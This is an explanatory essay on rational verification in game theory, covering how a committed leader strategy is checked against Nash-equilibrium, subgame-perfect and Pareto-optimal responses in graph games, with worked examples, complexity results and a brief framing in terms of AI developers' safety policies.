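# Nash equilibrium and Pareto optimality as models of how others respond to a committed AI system or safety policy

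## Checking a committed system against responders with goals

Rational verification is a method from computer science for testing a system whose designers have fixed its strategy in advance. It tests the system only against the ways other parties would respond if they pursued their own goals. This requires a model of how such parties respond, and two models dominate the field. In a Nash equilibrium, the parties act separately, and none of them can do better by changing only its own strategy. Under Pareto optimality, they act as a group and reach an outcome that they cannot improve for one member without making it worse for another.

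Researchers developed these tests for programs, communication protocols and robots. An AI developer creates a similar situation when it publishes a safety policy, which states what it or its AI system will do under given conditions, and rivals, customers, governments and other AI agents react. Applying rational verification to such a policy extrapolates from that work, and how far the extrapolation holds depends on the details of the method.

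### From every behaviour to every rational behaviour

To verify a system by model checking, engineers first model it, usually as a finite set of states and the possible moves between them. They then write a requirement, called a specification, in a formal language such as temporal logic, which can express that something must always hold or must eventually happen. A program works out whether the model meets the specification. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) calls model checking the most successful contemporary approach to formal verification.

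A system that deals with outsiders also needs a model of its surroundings. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, Brice's doctoral thesis from the academic year 2024–2025, gives the example of a hospital lift. Whenever someone presses the button for a floor, the lift must eventually go there, and in a hospital it is reasonable to demand this even if a mischievous child keeps pressing the button for floor 1. The natural model is a game between two players with opposite interests, in which the lift wins if it meets the requirement and the child wins otherwise. This is worst-case verification, which checks the requirement against every possible behaviour of the other parties.

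The same demand is too strict for a self-driving car. Brice supposes that the car's first goal is to kill nobody, inside or outside it, and its second is to reach its destination in a reasonable time. If the check has to allow for every driver in the world conspiring to kill the passenger, every useful car fails it, and the best strategy is to keep the car locked in a garage.

One remedy is to add assumptions about how the surroundings behave, but somebody has to write them down. Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, point out that a working model of a human being or a complex robot may be impossible to produce, while its high-level objectives are often easier to identify. For example, we may struggle to predict what a driver will do at a junction, but we can fairly safely assume that the driver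 wants to get home unhurt. Rational verification uses these objectives to check that a fixed strategy meets its requirement against every rational response, rather than every possible one.

Checking a strategy against only rational responses gives a weaker guarantee than checking it against all responses. A strategy that passes the worst-case check also passes the rational one, but the reverse isn't always true. The guarantee also depends on getting the responders' goals right. If the check assumes that drivers want to avoid a collision, it doesn't cover a driver who wants to hit the car.

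In some cases, though, no strategy can pass the worst-case check. *Rational Synthesis* (Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig, 2009) describes two computers that share files. Each wants to keep downloading for ever, neither gains anything by uploading, and a download succeeds only while the other computer uploads. The first computer's designer cannot guarantee any downloads against arbitrary behaviour, because the second computer may never upload. Now suppose the designer declares a tit-for-tat rule, under which the first computer uploads in the first round and then copies what the second computer did in the previous round. The second computer can then download infinitely often only if it uploads infinitely often, and those uploads are what the first computer needs. The declaration matters as much as the goals, because if the second computer's operator had never heard of the rule, they would have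 no reason to upload.

### The game graph

*As Soon as Possible but Rationally* (Bruyère, Grandmont and Raskin, 2024) models the problem as a game on a graph. The vertices are the possible situations, and the edges are the possible moves from one situation to the next. Each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses the next move when the game reaches it. Player 0, the leader, announces a strategy at the start and cannot change it afterwards. Players 1 to t, the responders, act knowing that strategy. A play is an infinite path through the graph from a starting vertex v₀, and a history is a finite opening stretch of a play. Plays are infinite because the theory was developed for systems that run without stopping. A game that ends in practice reaches a vertex whose only edge loops back to itself.

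Each player i has a set of target vertices Tᵢ and a weight function wᵢ, which assigns a whole number, zero or more, to every edge. Weights can stand for time, money or effort, and the same move can weigh differently on different players. If a play π = π₀π₁π₂… first reaches Tᵢ at position n, player i pays the sum of its weights up to that point:

costᵢ(π) = wᵢ(π₀, π₁) + wᵢ(π₁, π₂) + … + wᵢ(πₙ₋₁, πₙ)

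If the play never reaches Tᵢ, the cost is infinite. A lower cost is better, and nothing after the first visit to Tᵢ changes it. If all weights are zero, the cost is 0 when the play reaches Tᵢ and infinite otherwise, so only reaching Tᵢ matters. The threshold c is the highest cost to the leader that passes the check.

A small graph from the same paper has two responders, Square and Diamond, and every edge has weight 1 for every player. Square owns v₀ and can move to v₁ or v₂. The leader owns v₁ and can move to v₂ or v₃. Diamond owns v₂ and can move to v₄ or v₅. The game stays forever at v₃, v₄ or v₅ once it gets there, so five plays are possible. The leader wants to reach v₃ or v₄, Square wants v₃ or v₅, and Diamond wants v₁ or v₄.

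| Play | Leader's cost | Square's cost | Diamond's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ v₁ v₃ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| v₀ v₁ v₂ v₄ | 3 | ∞ | 1 |
| v₀ v₁ v₂ v₅ | ∞ | 3 | 1 |
| v₀ v₂ v₄ | 2 | ∞ | 2 |
| v₀ v₂ v₅ | ∞ | 2 | ∞ |

Suppose the leader commits to moving from v₁ to v₃, and the threshold is 2. Worst-case verification fails because Square may move to v₂ and Diamond may then move to v₅, in which case the leader never reaches a target. But Diamond would have to pass up its own target at v₄, one step away. If Diamond pursues its goal and moves to v₄, Square has an infinite cost, so Square does better to move to v₁, from which the leader moves to v₃. Bruyère and colleagues find that v₀ v₁ v₃ is the only rational response under either of their two models, so the commitment passes rational verification with a cost of exactly 2.

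### Strategies as finite machines

A strategy is a rule that gives a player's next move for every history ending at one of that player's vertices, so the move can depend on how the play reached that vertex. For example, Diamond may plan to go from v₂ to v₄ if the play came straight from v₀, and to v₅ if it came through v₁.

A graph with loops has infinitely many histories, so a strategy can be an infinite table, which no computer could read. Verification therefore uses strategies that a finite machine can carry out. The usual choice is a Mealy machine, which has a finite set of memory states, a starting state, and two functions. The update function takes the current memory state and the vertex the play has reached, and gives the next memory state. The next-move function takes the same two inputs and gives the player's move. The tit-for-tat rule for sharing files needs only two memory states,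 one for "the other computer uploaded last time" and one for "it did not". The machine starts in the first state.

In a nondeterministic Mealy machine, the two functions may return several permitted values, so the machine represents every strategy that stays within those permissions. Bruyère and colleagues give an example, on a different graph, with two memory states. In the starting state, the leader may wait at v₁ or move to v₃. When it visits v₃, it may stay in the same memory state or switch to the other, in which it must go from v₁ to v₂. Waiting for one step and waiting for a thousand are different strategies, so this machine covers infinitely many. A nondeterministic machine suits a description that leaves its implementers some choice. Bruyère and colleagues use the term universal verification when every strategy in the set has to pass, so the check fails if even one permitted strategy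 has a bad rational response.

Checking begins by merging the machine with the game. Each vertex of the merged graph pairs a vertex of the original graph with a state of the machine's memory, and only the moves that the machine permits remain. If the machine is nondeterministic, Brice assigns the choices it leaves open to a fictitious player called Demon, whose payoff is always zero. Because Demon never gains by changing his choice, none of his choices can break an equilibrium, and the analysis has to account for the choice that is worst for the leader. Building the merged graph takes only polynomial time, and the difficulty lies in reasoning about the responders.

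### The question for a fixed strategy

Write σ₀ for the leader's announced strategy. The general problem is then:

Does cost₀(π) ≤ c hold for every rational response π to σ₀?

In one version of the model, a rational response is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium among the responders. In the other, it is a play whose tuple of responders' costs is Pareto-optimal. In both, the leader's strategy stays fixed and only the responders look for something better.

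The check must hold for every rational response, which makes it demanding when there are many. When there are none, the strategy passes automatically, because a statement about all members of an empty set is true. Brice calls this the temptation of chaos. In his example, the players care about their long-run average reward, and rationality means subgame-perfect equilibrium, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium that rules out empty threats. The leader always receives 0, yet its strategy passes a check that requires more than 1, because the other players have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Rational responses can also be missing in games about reaching a target if weights can be negative. Bruyère and colleagues mention simple one-player cases with no rational response of either type, which is one of their reasons for keeping weights at zero or above.

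### Where the idea came from

The model of a player who moves first and cannot take the move back comes from economics. In *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (1934), the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a market in which a leading firm chooses how much to produce and a following firm observes that quantity before choosing its own. Suppose the price is 5,000 minus total output and each unit costs 1,000 to make. If the leader produces 2,000 units, the follower's best reply is 1,000, and the leader earns 2 million while the follower earns 1 million. If they had chosen simultaneously, each would have earned about 1.78 million. The leader's advantage depends on being unable to change its output. Once the follower has settled on 1,000 units, the leader could raise its profit to 2.25 million by cutting back to 1,500, and a follower who expected that cut would have produced more.

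Computer scientists came to the same structure through synthesis, the automatic construction of a system from its specification. In the classical problem, the system had to cope with a "hostile environment", as if everyone it dealt with had conspired to make it fail. Fisman and colleagues credit Krishnendu Chatterjee and Thomas Henzinger with being the first in this line of work to use game theory to model the agents around the system as rational, though only in a setting with exactly three players, one of them a fair scheduler. Fisman and colleagues' 2010 conference paper posed the general problem and named it rational synthesis. An algorithm receives the goals of the system and of each agent around it, and produces a strategy for each of them. The system must achieve its goal if everyone follows their strategy, and no agent may have a reason to depart from its own strategy when the system's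 is fixed.

In *Synthesis with rational environments*, Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi (2016) objected that this definition assumes cooperation. Agents may prefer a different equilibrium that is just as good for them, and sometimes there is no way to suggest one to them. In their stronger version, the system must achieve its goal in every equilibrium that contains its strategy.

*The Complexity of Rational Synthesis* (Condurache, Filiot and colleagues, 2016) shows the difference between the cooperative and strong definitions with a game on three vertices. The responder starts at vertex 1 and wants to reach vertex 3, but the only route goes through vertex 2. The leader wants the play to visit vertex 2 and chooses the move from there. If the leader announces that it will stay at vertex 2 forever, the responder cannot reach vertex 3. The responder might still go to vertex 2, so the strategy satisfies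 the cooperative definition, but it has no reason to, so the strategy fails the strong one. If the leader announces that it will move on to vertex 3, the responder will go to vertex 2 to reach its goal.

Verification starts from a strategy that has already been written, whereas synthesis searches for one. Gao, Gutierrez and Wooldridge, in *Iterated Boolean Games for Rational Verification*, trace the term "rational verification" to *Rational Verification*, a 2016 paper by Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues. The 2016 version has no leader. All the agents choose strategies that together form an equilibrium, and the problem is to decide whether a given property holds in some equilibrium or in all of them. Brice and colleagues added a designated leader in 2023. Using the same name for both versions causes some confusion, but Brice shows that for several standard classes of game, a problem of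 either type can be translated efficiently into the other, because merging the leader's machine into the graph leaves the leader with nothing to decide.

Condurache and colleagues note that more outcomes count when there is a leader, because only the responders must be content with their strategies, whereas without one the system under test must be too. For example, Stackelberg's leading firm produces 2,000 units but would rather cut back, so an analysis without a leader excludes that outcome. A developer may likewise want to drop its safety policy once rivals have reacted, but a check with a fixed leader evaluates the policy on the assumption that the developer will keep it.

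## Responders in Nash equilibrium

The mathematician John Nash described the equilibrium named after him in 1950. To adapt it to a leader with a fixed strategy σ₀, write σ for the full list of strategies, including σ₀, and ⟨σ⟩ for the play that results when everyone follows the list. Bruyère and colleagues count the responders' strategies as a Nash response to σ₀ if

costᵢ(⟨σ⟩) ≤ costᵢ(⟨τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ⟩)

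for every responder i and every strategy τᵢ that it could use instead. The left side is what responder i pays if it sticks to its plan. The right side is what it would pay after switching to τᵢ while everyone else's strategies, written σ₋ᵢ, stayed the same.

With a single responder, a Nash response is any play that gives the responder its lowest possible cost. With more responders, each one's best plan depends on what the others plan to do. The inequality covers only changes that one responder makes alone, so two responders can be stuck in an equilibrium they both dislike because neither can lower its own cost by changing plans alone. Responders who can agree on a joint change fit the Pareto model better.

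### Testing a single play

A strategy fails the check if there is a counterexample, meaning a Nash response under which the leader's cost exceeds the threshold c. We can test whether some equilibrium produces a given play by examining the play alone. This avoids searching through the responders' strategies, which would be infeasible because each one gives a move for every possible history. Brice describes the test as folklore in the field.

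The test uses the merged graph of the game and the leader's machine. For each vertex v where responder i moves, let Valᵢ(v) be the lowest cost that i can guarantee itself from v if everybody else tries to make its cost as high as possible. An algorithm can compute all these values in polynomial time. A play π is then the outcome of a Nash response exactly when

costᵢ(πₙπₙ₊₁πₙ₊₂…) ≤ Valᵢ(πₙ)

at every vertex πₙ where responder i moves before reaching its target. In words, a responder never has more left to pay than it could guarantee on its own against everyone else.

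If the inequality fails at some vertex, the responder who moves there could do better by leaving the play, whatever the others did, so the play can't come from an equilibrium. If the inequality holds everywhere, the players can plan to follow π and to act together against the first responder who leaves it. That responder would then do no better than Valᵢ, so it gains nothing by leaving.

In the small graph introduced earlier, Square moves at v₀, the leader at v₁ and Diamond at v₂. Diamond can guarantee itself a cost of 1 at v₂ by moving to v₄. Square's guarantee at v₀ depends on the leader's commitment. If the leader commits to v₃, Square can guarantee a cost of 2 by moving to v₁. If the leader commits to v₂, Square cannot guarantee any cost, because every route then leads to v₂, where Diamond can keep Square away from v₅.

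| Leader's commitment at v₁ | Play | Square at v₀: cost left / guarantee | Diamond at v₂: cost left / guarantee | Nash response? | Leader's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to v₃ | v₀ v₁ v₃ | 2 / 2 | does not move | yes | 2 |
| Move to v₃ | v₀ v₂ v₄ | ∞ / 2 | 1 / 1 | no | 2 |
| Move to v₃ | v₀ v₂ v₅ | 2 / 2 | ∞ / 1 | no | ∞ |
| Move to v₂ | v₀ v₂ v₄ | ∞ / ∞ | 1 / 1 | yes | 2 |
| Move to v₂ | v₀ v₂ v₅ | 2 / ∞ | ∞ / 1 | no | ∞ |
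| Move to v₂ | v₀ v₁ v₂ v₄ | ∞ / ∞ | already at target | yes | 3 |
| Move to v₂ | v₀ v₁ v₂ v₅ | 3 / ∞ | already at target | yes | ∞ |

The commitment to v₃ still passes. The commitment to v₂ has three Nash responses, and in one of them the leader never reaches a target, so this commitment fails for every finite threshold.

### How hard the check is

A larger graph has too many plays to list. The search for a counterexample is still finite because, if any exist, at least one consists of a finite opening followed by a cycle that repeats forever and reaches no new targets.

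The opening can still be extremely long. Bruyère and colleagues give an example with one responder, who can wait at a vertex or move on to a target that it shares with the leader. Each wait adds 1 to the leader's cost and nothing to the responder's. The responder does equally well by moving on after one step or after a million, so a Nash response can push the leader's cost above any threshold. A threshold of a million takes only 20 binary digits to write down, but the counterexample has to include more than a million steps of waiting.

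The solution is to describe a counterexample by its milestones rather than step by step. The milestones are the first visits to targets and to vertices where a responder has a finite guarantee to compare with its remaining cost. There are never more milestones than players and vertices combined. A Parikh automaton, which is a finite automaton with counters, represents the routes between milestones and records the weight each player accumulates along them. It's enough to test a responder at the first visit to each vertex, because weights are never negative, so its remaining cost can only fall after that.

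This puts the problem in coNP, the class of yes-or-no problems where every "no" has a short proof that a computer can verify quickly. Here, "no" means the check failed, and the proof is the compact description of a counterexample. The problem is also coNP-complete, meaning it's at least as hard as every other problem in the class. No known algorithm solves such problems in polynomial time on all inputs. Brice and colleagues had already proved the same result for games where every move has weight 1, and Bruyère and colleagues extended it to arbitrary non-negative weights.

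In practice, a failed check tells the engineer more than a passed one. It produces a specific course of events to study, and the engineer can confirm that no responder would want to depart from it. There is generally no equally short proof that a strategy passes, so the engineer has to trust that the search was complete. The classification describes the worst case, and many particular games may be easy. But the difficulty also depends on the size of the merged graph. A rule that has to remember 20 separate yes-or-no facts may need more than a million memory states, which would make the merged graph more than a million times the size of the original.

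Most of the difficulty comes from the number of candidates. Brice and colleagues also studied the simpler problem of checking whether a given description of everyone's strategies contains only equilibria, and found polynomial-time algorithms for four of the five kinds of game they considered.

Bruyère and colleagues found, to their surprise, that verification remains coNP-complete for a nondeterministic machine, even though every strategy the machine permits has to pass. A counterexample needs only one permitted strategy and one bad response to it. In the merged graph, a single play fixes both the leader's and the responders' choices, so the algorithm can guess them together. Any choices that the machine leaves open elsewhere can help to punish a responder who deviates from the play.

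With a nondeterministic machine, the problem is coNP-hard even when there is only one responder. Bruyère and colleagues prove this using the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two piles with equal sums. In their game, the leader's machine lets it put each number in either pile. Both players want low scores. The leader's score is the sum of the first pile, and the responder's score falls as the sum of the second pile grows. Bruyère and colleagues design the game so that the responder is willing to enter this part of it only if the second pile holds at least half the total. The leader exceeds its threshold only if the first pile also holds at least half. Finding an equilibrium that is bad for the leader therefore means finding an equal split, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general method.

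### More than one equilibrium

The commitment to v₂ in the small graph has three Nash responses, with costs to the leader of 2, 3 and infinity. The definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which one will occur. In the third response, Diamond has already reached its target at v₁, so it is indifferent between moving to v₄ and v₅. If it chooses v₅, Square gets what it wants and the leader's cost is infinite.

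The check therefore has to cover every equilibrium, and a strategy fails if even one is bad. This is cautious, but it can reject strategies that would usually work well. A designer who expects the responders to settle on one of the better equilibria needs a reason, such as a convention they already follow, and has to include it in the model. Otherwise, it is safer to change the commitment. If the leader promises to move to v₃ instead, this removes all three equilibria and leaves a single response, which suits the leader.

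### Empty threats

Some equilibria exist only because of threats that nobody would carry out. The test with Valᵢ allows these equilibria because it assumes the other players will punish a responder who leaves the play, even if they harm themselves by doing so.

*The Weak Negotiation Function* (Brice, 2026) gives a two-move example with two players, here called Ada and Ben. Ada can stay where she is or move to a gate. At the gate, Ben can stay or move on to a goal that both want to reach. In one equilibrium, Ada moves to the gate and Ben moves to the goal. In another, Ada stays where she is because Ben plans to stay at the gate. Neither can gain by switching alone, because Ada would get stuck at the gate and Ben's plan makes no difference if Ada never gets there. But if Ada did move to the gate, Ben would do better to go on to the goal.

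Suppose a leader also wants the play to reach the goal. Its strategy fails the Nash check because Ada might stay where she is, though staying makes sense only if she believes Ben would act against his own interests.

A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases. It is a Nash equilibrium that remains one after every history, including histories that would never occur if everyone followed their plans. The equilibrium in which Ada stays put isn't subgame-perfect, because once she is at the gate, Ben would gain by changing his plan. In rational verification, the leader's strategy again stays fixed, and only the responders' plans must meet this condition.

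Brice finds these equilibria with the negotiation function, which repeatedly updates how much each player can demand at each vertex. In the first round, each player assumes that all the others may be hostile. Ben can secure the goal from the gate, but Ada can secure nothing, because Ben might refuse to move. In the second round, a threat counts only if the player making it would still get what they could secure in the first round. Ben can no longer threaten to stay at the gate, so Ada can now secure the goal too. A third round changes nothing. A play can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when it meets all the final demands, and from a Nash equilibrium exactly when it meets all the first-round demands.

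Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium, so a strategy that passes for all Nash responses also passes for all subgame-perfect ones. The reverse isn't true, as Ada and Ben show. Checking only the subgame-perfect responses gives a weaker guarantee but can be harder, as Brice and colleagues found when they compared the two versions for five kinds of game.

| What the players care about | Check against Nash responses | Check against subgame-perfect responses |
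|---|---|---|
| Which vertices the play visits infinitely often (parity games) | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Reaching a target in as few moves as possible | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Keeping a running total, such as fuel or money, from falling below zero | undecidable | undecidable |
| A sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less | at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem | at least as hard as the target discounted-sum problem |
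| Average reward in the long run | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers generally believe that its hardest problems are harder than any in coNP. For games about reaching a target quickly, a designer may therefore choose the Nash check even if subgame-perfect equilibrium describes the responders better. If the strategy passes, it also has the subgame-perfect guarantee. If it fails, the counterexample may depend on an empty threat, so the designer has to check whether it matters.

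"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. For Nash responses in games with a running total, a search will eventually find a counterexample if one exists, but may run forever otherwise. The target discounted-sum problem is to decide whether discounted rewards can add up to an exact figure, and nobody had found an algorithm for it when Brice wrote his thesis. The way a modeller describes the responders' goals can therefore determine whether a check is possible at all.

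### When there is no rational response

Using subgame-perfect equilibrium creates another problem, because some games have no such equilibrium. This leads to the temptation of chaos, in which a strategy passes the test because there are no rational responses to it.

A game between Ada and Ben shows how such an equilibrium can fail to exist. They take turns, and each can pass the turn to the other or end the game. Each wants to maximize their own long-run average reward. If they pass forever, Ada receives 0 and Ben receives 3. If Ada ends the game, both receive 1, and if Ben ends it, both receive 2.

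Suppose that from some point on, Ada never plans to end the game. Ben then does best to keep passing and collect 3, which leaves Ada with 0, so she would gain by ending it. So however long the game has lasted, Ada must plan to end it at some later turn. But just before each of those turns, Ben would rather end the game himself and receive 2 than let Ada end it and receive 1. Ada can foresee this, so at any turn when she plans to end the game, she would do better to pass and wait for Ben. Every set of plans gives one of them a reason to change at some point, so no subgame-perfect equilibrium exists.

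An algorithm that searches for passing strategies might even select one because it puts the responders in this situation.

Brice and colleagues propose a stronger check, achaotic rational verification, in which the leader's strategy has to meet its requirement against every response that is as rational as possible. Each responder may forgo a gain of up to ε, where ε is the smallest value for which an equilibrium exists. For Ada and Ben, that value is 1. In one such equilibrium, both plan to end the game at every turn, and Ada receives 1 when passing once would have brought her 2. If the leader receives 0 however they play, its strategy now correctly fails a requirement of more than 1.

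Finding the smallest ε adds a manageable amount of computation. For games about long-run averages, Brice shows that a smallest ε always exists and can be written with polynomially many digits. An algorithm can therefore find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, solving an NP problem each time to check whether an equilibrium exists. Solving one more NP problem shows whether any of the resulting equilibria is bad for the leader. The whole task is complete for Pᴺᴾ, the class of problems a computer could solve in polynomial time if it got instant answers to NP problems.

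Among the five kinds of game in the table, achaotic verification gives a different answer only for subgame-perfect responses in games about long-run averages. In the other cases, a rational response always exists and the two checks agree. A response is guaranteed to exist partly because the leader's strategy is a finite machine. Brice describes a leader with unlimited memory that rewards a responder more the longer it waits before making a particular move. The responder wants to move eventually but can always gain by waiting longer, so it has no best response.

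Brice's 2026 paper also studies a looser form of equilibrium, the weak subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which players consider only deviations that change a finite number of their decisions. Such equilibria always exist in games whose payoffs are long-run averages. In the game above, one such equilibrium is for Ada always to pass and Ben always to plan to end the game. Ben would gain only by passing forever, which would mean changing his plan infinitely many times. In these games, a check based on weak equilibria would never pass a strategy merely because no equilibrium response exists, but it would assume that responders overlook some profitable changes.

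### What responders know about each other

Nash equilibrium also assumes that the responders know one another's strategies, but they learn only the leader's strategy from its announcement. *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* (Nakanishi, Takata and Seki, 2024) argues that this assumption is often too strong and replaces it with a weaker one about what the players know.

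The model has a set of possible worlds, each of which specifies a strategy for every player. Players know their own strategies but may not know which world they are in. A player is rational in a given world if no other strategy would do at least as well in all the worlds the player considers possible and better in at least one of them. Rationality is common knowledge if everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The check covers every combination of strategies compatible with common knowledge of rationality.

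Suppose two firms each choose between two plug designs without knowing the other's choice, and both profit only if their designs match. If they choose different designs, both have acted reasonably, since each could have expected the other to choose the same design as it did. But the mismatch is not a Nash equilibrium, because either firm would have switched if it had known the other's choice. A Nash check would therefore exclude this outcome, while a check based on common knowledge of rationality would include it.

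The check based on common knowledge also includes every Nash equilibrium. If the players know each other's strategies, the model needs only one possible world, in which each player is doing the best it can. The check is therefore at least as strict as the Nash check. Its larger set of responses is easier to defend when responders first meet after a policy comes out and have had no chance to learn each other's habits.

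Nakanishi and colleagues worked out how much harder this extra caution makes the check in games without a designated leader. In the games they studied, each player either wins or loses and chooses moves by looking only at the current vertex. A logical formula about which vertices the play keeps visiting determines who wins. For these games, the Nash check is complete for Π₂ᴾ, a complexity class one level above coNP. A typical problem in this class is to decide whether, for every choice of one set of values, there is a choice of another set that makes a formula true.

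The paper does not determine the exact difficulty of the check based on common knowledge. It shows that the check is at least as hard as every problem in Σ₂ᴾ, a class whose typical problems ask whether one choice works against every reply. The paper's algorithm may take exponential time even if it can guess correctly and get instant answers to NP problems, because the model may need a separate world for each combination of strategies. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the graph.

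They also consider a version that limits the number of worlds to a polynomial in the size of the graph, since players with limited time and computing power could hardly reason about more. That version is no harder than the Nash check for the same games, because it also lies in Π₂ᴾ. It still covers every Nash equilibrium and the mismatched plugs, which take only four worlds to model.

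## Responders who reach a Pareto-optimal outcome

The two firms with mismatched plugs would both have profited if they had agreed on a design first. Pareto optimality models responders who can make such agreements. It treats them as a single player with several targets. This player may be one agent, such as a company that wants to launch a product early and keep its costs down, or it may represent separate parties that can, as Bruyère and colleagues put it, "collaborate and agree on trade-offs".

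### Undominated cost tuples

Each play π gives the responders a tuple of costs, (cost₁(π), …, costₜ(π)), which excludes the leader's cost. One tuple dominates another if none of its entries is higher and at least one is lower. A play is a Pareto-optimal response to the leader's strategy σ₀ if it follows σ₀ and no other play that follows σ₀ has a tuple that dominates its own.

Suppose there are two responders, and the possible cost tuples are (2, 7), (5, 3) and (6, 3). The tuple (5, 3) dominates (6, 3) because the first responder's cost is lower by 1 and the second's is the same. Neither (2, 7) nor (5, 3) dominates the other, since each is better for one responder, so both count as rational outcomes. The lower total of (5, 3) doesn't count in its favor, because the responders' costs may be in different units, such as days and dollars, which can't be meaningfully added.

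As long as weights are non-negative whole numbers, at least one undominated tuple exists. If a tuple is dominated, we can move to one that dominates it, and this process must end because the costs can't keep falling forever. So a strategy can't pass the Pareto check merely because it has no rational response, as can happen with subgame-perfect equilibrium.

In the small graph with Square and Diamond, suppose the leader commits to moving from v₁ to v₂. The four possible plays give Square and Diamond these costs:

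- v₀ v₂ v₅ gives (2, ∞)
- v₀ v₁ v₂ v₅ gives (3, 1)
- v₀ v₁ v₂ v₄ gives (∞, 1)
- v₀ v₂ v₄ gives (∞, 2)

The tuple (3, 1) dominates the last two tuples. Both remaining plays end at v₅, where the leader never reaches a target, so the commitment also fails the Pareto check.

### Choosing an outcome and sticking to it

The model doesn't determine which undominated outcome the group will choose, because it doesn't include bargaining power or fairness. Most groups would probably prefer (3, 1) to (2, ∞), since Square loses only one step and Diamond gets its target, but the model can't rank the two. The check therefore has to cover every undominated outcome, just as the Nash check covers every equilibrium.

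The play v₀ v₂ v₅ also shows how much cooperation the model assumes. Diamond has to give up a target that is one step away and move to v₅ so that Square can arrive one step sooner. This sacrifice is why the play isn't a Nash response. The group has to be able to communicate, agree on a plan and hold its members to it, even when one of them would gain by breaking it. This isn't a problem for a single company weighing its own goals, but it is much harder for a group of rivals, and competition law may forbid them to make such an agreement.

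Brihaye, Bruyère and Reghem (2023), in *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis with Quantitative Reachability Objectives*, note that the two models coincide when there is a single responder with a single target. In general, each model includes some responses that the other excludes, and a strategy may pass one check and fail the other. A designer who doesn't know whether the responders can cooperate has reason to run both checks.

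We can also require the responders' outcome to be both a Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimal. *The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (Bhaduri, 2025) studies games where everyone moves simultaneously and each player either meets its goal or doesn't. The problem is to find a Nash equilibrium such that no play, equilibrium or not, satisfies all of the equilibrium's winners and another player too. If we apply the same idea to the commitment to v₂ in the small graph, only v₀ v₁ v₂ v₅ remains. It gives the responders (3, 1), and neither can gain by deviating alone, so the agreement needs no enforcement.

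Combining Nash equilibrium with Pareto optimality suits responders who can talk but can't make binding agreements. A game may have no equilibrium that meets both conditions, in which case a check that covers only such equilibria would pass any strategy. Bhaduri asks only whether at least one exists, in games without a leader. When the players' goals are to reach a target, his algorithm runs in polynomial time if it gets instant answers to NP problems.

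### Stackelberg-Pareto games

Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines (2021), in *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis (Full Version)*, introduced a model that combines a committed leader with a responder who has several goals, as an alternative to the equilibria used in earlier work on rational synthesis. The goals are yes-or-no, so an outcome is the set of goals that the responder meets. One outcome dominates another if it includes all the same goals and at least one more.

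One of their examples shows how a leader can influence which outcomes are undominated. The responder has three goals. It starts at v₀ and can stop at v₁ or go on to v₂. From v₂, it can stop at v₄ or go on to v₃, where the leader chooses between v₅ and v₇. Once play reaches v₇, it stays there. From v₅, the responder can stop at v₆ or return to v₃, where the leader chooses again. The table compares three strategies for the leader.

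| Where the play ends | Responder's goals met | Leader's goal | Always choose v₅ | Always choose v₇ | Choose v₅ first, then v₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | third | missed | dominated | undominated | dominated |
| v₄ | first | missed | undominated | dominated | dominated |
| Alternating between v₃ and v₅ forever | second | missed | dominated | impossible | impossible |
| v₆ | second and third | met | undominated | impossible | undominated |
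| v₇ | first and second | met | impossible | undominated | undominated |

Both simple strategies fail, because each leaves one bad ending undominated. The third strategy passes because it keeps both good endings available. The responder can still stop at v₁ or v₄, but it can do better than either. To follow this strategy, the leader has to remember whether the play has already visited v₃.

When goals have costs, a delay can have the same effect. In an example from Brihaye and colleagues, the responder has three targets. In one play, the responder's costs are (3, ∞, ∞) and the leader never reaches its own target. No other play's costs dominate these. If the leader waits one step along the way, the costs become (4, ∞, ∞). Another play, which is good for the leader, gives the responder costs of (4, ∞, 7), so it now dominates the play in which the leader misses its target.

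Finding a strategy like this is much harder than checking one. Bruyère and colleagues showed in 2021 that the search is NEXPTIME-complete when the goals are to reach a target. NEXPTIME contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that may be exponentially long. Brihaye and colleagues obtained the same result for costs when all players share one weight function. *Stackelberg-Pareto Synthesis (Extended Version)* (2022) found that the search is easier, only NP-complete, when each goal is to keep returning to certain vertices forever.

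### Searching for a better play

If the leader's machine is deterministic, only the responders have choices left in the merged graph. To look for a counterexample, Bruyère and colleagues' 2024 algorithm guesses a play that ends in a repeating cycle and gives the leader a cost above c. As in the Nash check, the algorithm describes the play by its milestones. It then computes the responders' cost tuple, p = (p₁, …, pₜ), and checks whether any other play in the merged graph dominates p. If none does, the guessed play is a counterexample and the leader's strategy fails.

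This last question makes the Pareto check harder than the Nash check, which uses easily computed guarantees, one for each vertex where a responder moves. Domination doesn't reduce to one number per vertex, because a better play must do well on several targets at once. To find such a play, the algorithm picks a responder j who is to gain, then searches for a play with costⱼ < pⱼ and costᵢ ≤ pᵢ for every other responder i.

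This search is NP-complete even if every weight is zero, because it can encode the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. The graph has a series of forks, one for each variable, where going left makes the variable true and going right makes it false. The formula is a list of conditions, each with its own target. A branch contains a vertex of a condition's target if that choice satisfies the condition. A play that reaches every target therefore gives values that make the whole formula true, and nobody knows a fast general method for finding such values.

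We can now restate what it means for a strategy to pass:

For every play that costs the leader more than c, there is another play that dominates it.

Bruyère and colleagues prove that the Pareto check is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class one level above coNP, whose characteristic pattern is "for every … there is …". The Nash check for the same games is only coNP-complete. A counterexample to the Pareto check is harder to confirm, because a computer still has to rule out every better play, which may take another long search.

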